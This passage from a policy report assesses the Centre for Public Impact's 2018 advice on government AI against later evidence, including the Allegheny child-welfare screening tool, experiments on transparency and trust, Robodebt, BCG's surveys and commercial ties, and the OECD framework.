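Stanford's second evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), found similar but less certain results. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by 32%, the gap in removals disappeared, and the gap in cases opened for services fell, but only the last change was statistically significant. The "after" period, October 2019 to March 2021, included the first year of the pandemic. The summary also covers a randomised trial in Colorado, where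 a similar tool halved the racial gap in investigations. Random assignment gives better evidence than a comparison over time, but Colorado's tool and staff were different.

Screeners in Allegheny probably treat Black and white children more equally with the tool than without it. The scores themselves could still be unfair, and disability is also a concern. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a 2023 American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found higher risk scores for households with disabled residents.

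In October 2026 Allegheny County still described the tool as in use. Families had much less access to it than researchers did. In 2022 parents could not learn their own scores, and the county had resisted a judge's demand for one. Dalton worried that sharing scores would discourage people from seeking help. Two Colorado counties with similar tools took the opposite view, and a manager in one called it unethical to keep the score from a family.

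### Does openness raise trust?

CPI expected outside scrutiny to help governments win support for AI. Research on openness in general only weakly supports this. Ripamonti's literature review found that observational studies often link transparency with trust, but that many take both measures from the same source, which can inflate the link. Experiments avoid this problem and have more ambiguous results. In *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020), Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two experiments whose results went against their expectations, and concluded that the popular belief that transparency affects trust needed a more critical look.

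The effect of openness about algorithms depends on what a government discloses. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) separately tested access to the algorithm and an explanation of its decision, using two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. The effects differed between the two cases.

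*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, but access mattered too, and both had more effect where officials had more discretion. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The finding that explanations help has therefore held up better than the finding that access matters less.

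In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues tested explanations in a more realistic setting, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. In the first experiment, 717 people saw either no explanation, an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. All three types of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how to get the outcome they wanted, which had a limited further effect.

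Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a government could gain trust with an explanation that tells people little about whether the decision was right. The experiments measure support, and a more trusted system is not necessarily more accurate, nor does the government necessarily have a right to use it.

Being honest about a system's weaknesses may even reduce trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom that used short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When the descriptions stressed that AI was hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control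 fell sharply. Governments should fix those problems, since hiding them would keep trust high only until people found out.

Fixing them may not win everyone over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and didn't change benefit recipients' basic rejection of AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which did the work with the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical. This is a problem for surveys like BCG's, because the answers of a majority who will never face a welfare algorithm can outweigh those of the people who will.

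There are good reasons for openness even if it doesn't increase trust. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure exposes bias, lets people challenge errors and pushes organisations to understand their own systems. In Allegheny, the Carnegie Mellon team could measure the racial gap in the scores because the county had given it data. But *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) criticises the usual focus on technical material, which the public often cannot understand or act on. The mother in the housing example needs an explanation that lists "one child" rather than the code, because people affected by a decision need information they can use.

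*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), about Canada's public register of government AI, warns that selective disclosure can look like accountability without providing it, and can erode trust over time. CPI's advice on extended scrutiny therefore holds up well as a way to find faults but is weaker as a way to win trust. It would have been better if it had included a duty to explain each decision to the person affected.

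### The rest of the action plan

CPI's advice to maintain AI systems has the clearest support. Durham stopped using HART because of the work needed to maintain it. In Allegheny, screeners sometimes saw the wrong scores because of a technical fault that lasted more than two years before the county fixed it.

The evidence on AI literacy is more complicated. In its review of the research, Allegheny County acknowledges that even after training, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to find out, and not knowing made screeners trust it less. Yet when the fault produced wrong scores, screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on the screen, evidently because they were using what they knew about the families.

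Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar independence in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match the score. This supports CPI's advice that frontline staff should keep questioning a system's conclusions, though knowledge of the case seems to help them at least as much as knowledge of AI. CPI's plan to educate the wider public has not been tested.

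Both tools had a specific task, as CPI recommended, but HART shows that a specific task may still not be doable. The model and the officers each put nearly half of the suspects in the wrong group.

Nobody has properly tested CPI's first point, about understanding users' real needs, which would require comparing a tool designed with its users to one designed without them. Some evidence suggests that Allegheny could have done better. Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, told the Associated Press that his team had little input into the tool's development. In seven discussion groups, the 35 participants (parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers) were mostly negative about such tools, and their suggestions included giving the money to families instead. The Max Planck Society reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI, even when they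 are paid to guess accurately. A design team would do better to ask the recipients while it can still decide not to build the tool.

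## How was the work received, and how has CPI's position changed?

CPI launched both of its 2018 reports to senior officials, at the OECD's integrity forum in Paris and at the Tallinn Digital Summit, which CPI says ministers from 26 countries attended. Flood, writing for a British site on public-sector technology, and ITS International, a transport technology magazine, covered the AI report that week. Both listed the plan's five points, but neither included an outside opinion or asked for evidence that it would win public support. Danny Buerkli complained that on AI in government "we either hear hype or horror".

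After that, the AI report seems to have had little influence. Governments, parliaments and academics appear to have cited it rarely, and it attracted hardly any published criticism. CPI's other work has reached a wider audience. The *Long-term insights report* on human services from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet cites a 2022 CPI guide to Human Learning Systems, an approach to public management that has little to do with the 2018 advice on AI.

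In 2020 the British government hired CPI to interview the most senior civil servants of 15 countries ahead of a Public Leaders' Summit. Under the Cabinet Office's *DPS Framework Schedule 4* (2020), CPI would receive £50,773 and had about five weeks to do the interviews, write a paper on what they had in common and prepare a one-page profile of each country. The summit's theme was cooperation between public services, and the specification does not mention AI. AI comes up only in CPI's bid, which cites the Tallinn and OECD presentations to show that CPI was used to working with people at this level.

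### BCG's interest in AI

CPI is in an awkward position when it tells governments how to make AI work, because BCG, which founded the charity and still helps to fund it, earns money by advising governments.

CPI replies in *Our relationship with BCG* that it is an independent registered charity with purely charitable aims and a range of funders. It also acknowledges that BCG still gives it a grant, that senior BCG staff sit on its board of trustees, and that the two work together on some programmes. These ties are long-standing. BCG's chairman, Hans-Paul Bürkner, was one of CPI's first trustees, according to *BCG launches not-for-profit Centre for Public Impact*, and CPI's executive director, Adrian Brown, had worked at BCG.

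It is hard to tell how much CPI depends on BCG's money. The Charity Commission's *Centre for Public Impact Europe* lists the British charity's 2024 income as £2.96 million. About 23% came from donations and legacies and the rest from charitable activities, which include contracts and grants for particular projects. These figures don't identify the donors. The charity also receives financial support from CPI's Swiss foundation, so some of BCG's money could reach it that way.

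The overlap in people between BCG and CPI is easier to see. Miguel Carrasco is a senior partner at BCG, founded its Center for Digital Government and chairs CPI in Australia and New Zealand. He was the first-named author of BCG's paper on its 2018 survey, BCG's 2026 survey and *Trust Imperative 5.0*, the May 2026 report on AI checks in government. The press release from Salesforce (2026) about that report lists both his BCG and CPI titles, and in it he says the aim is to get more AI projects into production faster.

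BCG and Salesforce, which sells AI software to governments, jointly paid for that report. BCG's *Public-Private Cooperation* lists Salesforce as a technology partner alongside Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The report praises New South Wales for replacing a risk assessment that could take 40 hours with a first check that takes under 30 minutes. It also criticizes agencies for asking vendors for evidence they cannot supply, such as how another company trained its model. Both points may well be right, but they suit the companies that paid for the report.

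CPI's contribution to the report is unclear. Three of its staff are thanked for their input, and both CPI and Salesforce present the report as joint work with BCG. But BCG's summary describes a collaboration with Salesforce and does not mention CPI.

Some of this advice goes against the commercial interest, and having such an interest does not make advice wrong. Few vendors would welcome CPI's 2018 call for outsiders to examine their code. The May report also acknowledges that some agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one, may be unsuitable for government, particularly for decisions about rights, eligibility or access to services.

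The interest is more likely to affect which questions people ask. On its page about the May report, CPI says the challenge is "no longer whether governments should use AI" but how they can adopt it responsibly. That may be true of governments as a whole, but for any particular system, the first decision is still whether to use AI at all.

### The OECD's framework

The OECD does leave that decision open. In *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it tells governments to start from the problem and to accept that AI may not be the best solution. It cites research by RAND, an American research institute, which found that AI projects often fail because people misunderstand the problem or use AI unnecessarily. This finding supports the first point of CPI's plan, about users' real needs, better than anything CPI published in 2018.

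The OECD groups its advice into enablers, guardrails and engagement. Enablers are what a government needs to use AI, such as good data, skills, money and the ability to buy technology well. Guardrails include laws, guidance, transparency, risk management and oversight. Engagement means involving the public, civil servants and other countries. CPI's advice on literacy would fit under enablers, extended scrutiny mostly under guardrails, and work with users under engagement. The OECD also shares CPI's worry about too much caution and says that using AI "cannot be risk free". These ideas are common in the field, so the similarity is not evidence that the OECD took them from CPI.

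The OECD covers much that CPI's summary left out, including binding rules, impact assessments and audits. It also disagrees with CPI about scale. CPI wanted governments to pick specific, doable tasks, whereas the OECD wants them to rethink whole processes, because otherwise they may automate inefficiency. In the invented housing case, the council followed CPI's advice and chose a tool to check applicants' documents. An official following the OECD might first run a "sludge audit", a structured search for the steps that make people give up on a process, and find that the council could stop asking for half the documents. The council would probably have missed this option under CPI's plan, though it would be cheaper than any software.

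### The 2023 note and earned legitimacy

CPI began to distance itself from its early advice in June 2023, when it added the note to *Destination unknown*. It said that AI and the debate about its ethics had moved fast, and that its own purpose and approach had changed. CPI left the paper online and did not say which parts it no longer believed. It promised "a refreshed vision for the responsible use of AI", but does not seem to have published anything under that name.

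In the May 2026 report, BCG repeated at least one argument from the 2017 paper, that a government too far behind companies and the public may lose people's confidence. The note is too vague to show whether CPI dropped this argument in 2023 or held it all along.

In October 2023 CPI devoted an episode of its podcast, *Earned legitimacy*, to the subject. The guests were Oliver Escobar, a professor of public policy at Edinburgh; Jaime Junior, who works for a disability network in the Detroit area; and Cathie Christenson of the City of Calgary. CPI introduced the episode by saying that many communities distrust their governments and that earning their trust is gradual work.

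The word "earned" improves on the 2018 references to a legitimacy gap, which made people's discomfort look like the problem. If legitimacy has to be earned, the government has to change its own behaviour first.

### Relational infrastructure

Anika Baset and Gabrielle Beran published CPI's fullest recent statement on AI, *Relational infrastructure*, on 18 August 2026. They use the term to mean the structures, institutions, incentives and planned opportunities that let people communicate, act together and form common knowledge with each other and with their government.

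They argue that a technology does good only when a society builds relationships and institutions around it. Their examples are the printing press, which needed readers and places to debate; the COVID-19 vaccines, which needed cooperation between researchers, governments and communities; and the internet, which many kinds of organisation govern together. The history is inaccurate in places. For example, they put the Renaissance after Gutenberg, although it was well under way in Italy before he printed anything. CPI again generalised from successes, as it had in 2018.

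The Centre for Public Impact (CPI) expects three benefits for governments using AI. Officials learn faster because they listen to frontline staff and treat each system as "something to learn from rather than a decision to defend". Communities can work out together which trade-offs they accept, a task AI cannot do for them. People are also more likely to trust decisions they took part in. CPI's model for this is vTaiwan, a Taiwanese initiative in which members of the public deliberate and make recommendations to the government.

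This goes well beyond the 2018 plan, under which governments would mostly explain AI to people and let them examine it. CPI now wants funding for shared governance, lasting channels for participation, and an open acknowledgement of past harms and imbalances of power. This kind of participation would have given the housing council a way to decide what should earn a higher score.

Relational infrastructure is a very broad term, though, so it is difficult to say when a government lacks it or has enough of it. The term covers a mentoring community for journalists, vTaiwan and a wildfire partnership organised by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. CPI admits that relationships are hard to measure and to justify in a business case. It hopes that savings from AI will pay for them, but a finance ministry could keep the money instead.

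CPI also remains keen on AI. It suggests, for example, that AI could analyse data shared between social services, find patterns and help staff target their support. Allegheny County's tool already does something close to this. CPI asks for the data to be secure, but in this example it says nothing about bias or about families seeing their scores.

### What Robodebt shows

CPI's main example of failure in government is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid social security. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, it ran from 2015 to 2019 and sent people on welfare debt notices based on a largely automated calculation. Many of the debts were wrong, the scheme was unlawful, and the government had to repay the money. CPI attributes the harm to a government introducing technology without respect, an understanding of relationships or community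 trust.

Robodebt did not use AI. In *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, Bushell-Embling (2023) quoted Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, who said the system had simply applied human decisions on a large scale. CPI calls Robodebt technology rather than AI, so the example is fair, though it may understate the danger of AI. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme warned that AI could make such failures faster, larger and harder to trace, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Government use of data in a post Robodebt world*.

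But a lack of trust was only part of what went wrong. The government had no legal basis for the debts, and good relations with welfare recipients would not have created one. Greater trust might even have done harm, because people who trust a debt notice are less likely to question it. The best argument for CPI's approach is that closer contact with recipients could have exposed the errors sooner, but recipients also needed someone with the power to cancel the debts.

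### CPI's AI programmes

CPI now runs AI programmes as well as giving advice. It says it works with more than 70 partners in 24 European countries to teach AI skills to 20,000 underserved learners. It helped design Google.org's AI Collaboratives, which try to get tools such as wildfire detection to the organisations best placed to use them. It also manages a $30 million initiative to help non-profits, social enterprises and universities improve public services with AI.

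In August 2026 CPI was "about to launch" an Australian report with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, on how AI might change what citizens expect of government. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December. These programmes may do a great deal of good, and they give CPI experience it lacked in 2018. But the objection about BCG's interest now also applies to CPI's partners Google and Amazon, which both sell AI to governments.

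### BCG's 2026 survey

BCG's latest survey, published a month before CPI's article, had a much more urgent tone. Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026) concluded that "standing still is no longer an option" in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*. They asked people how comfortable they were with nine uses of AI, including these six.

| Use of AI by government | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) |
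|---|---|---|
| Giving information and services at any hour through chatbots or agents | 66 | 28 |
| Detecting fraud and following it up automatically | 63 | 31 |
| Finding services a person qualifies for and acting on their behalf | 60 | 33 |
| Handling administrative tasks from start to finish | 57 | 37 |
| Analysing social media to gauge public opinion | 56 | 36 |
| Deciding automatically who gets approval or access to services | 52 | 41 |

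More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with each of the nine uses, but none of these was in criminal justice, the one area where opponents had outnumbered supporters in 2018. BCG describes the sample as representative of the general population, although, as in 2018, it included only internet users.

BCG says the results give governments a "mandate" to embrace AI, which is a generous reading. Carrasco and colleagues report that 70% of people have a neutral or positive view of AI, but their figures for different levels of skill imply that only a little over a third think the benefits of AI in government outweigh the risks. About 65% want a human involved in every case or at least in complex ones, and 22% would let AI handle everything.

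The case for speed comes mainly from a comparison between countries. In countries where people tend to think their government is adopting AI too slowly, they are less satisfied with its digital services. Satisfaction shows no similar drop where people think it is moving too fast. Carrasco and colleagues infer that governments have more to lose by seeming too slow than by seeming too fast. However, people may call their government slow just because its website is bad, so the comparison cannot show that more AI would make them more satisfied.

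Carrasco and colleagues also warn that opinions may harden as people see more of AI, so governments should act while the public is still receptive. They already see signs of this. People with more AI skills are generally more willing to let an AI agent act for them, but experts are more cautious, and BCG expects the wider public to become more cautious too. CPI draws nearly the opposite conclusion on its page about the May report, saying that adoption should "move at the speed of trust". If people are likely to become more sceptical as they learn more, rushing to act before then is a poor way to earn their support.

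BCG and CPI agree on a good deal, including AI literacy and human involvement. They differ most over the public's role. BCG mostly treats people as customers who compare the government's website with Amazon's, and says officials should measure their comfort, while CPI wants people to help govern the system.

The difference affects how each explains failure. Carrasco and colleagues describe a European child benefits scandal in which a faulty algorithm led a government to accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, and public anger brought the government down. They conclude that governments should not build AI on top of a broken service, while CPI draws a lesson about relationships from Robodebt.

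BCG's remedies are more practical than CPI's. When BCG asked people to pick the two things that would most increase their trust in government AI, about a third chose an appeal with human review, and similar shares chose public reports on performance and regular independent audits. Technical documentation, testing before launch and certification by a regulator were less popular, although two months earlier BCG had listed all three among the most reliable ways to show that AI is safe. One of the survey's six recommendations is therefore to give people safeguards they can see and use, including human appeals. In its August article, CPI asks for lasting channels of participation and accountability but does not mention a right of appeal for someone like the mother on the housing list.
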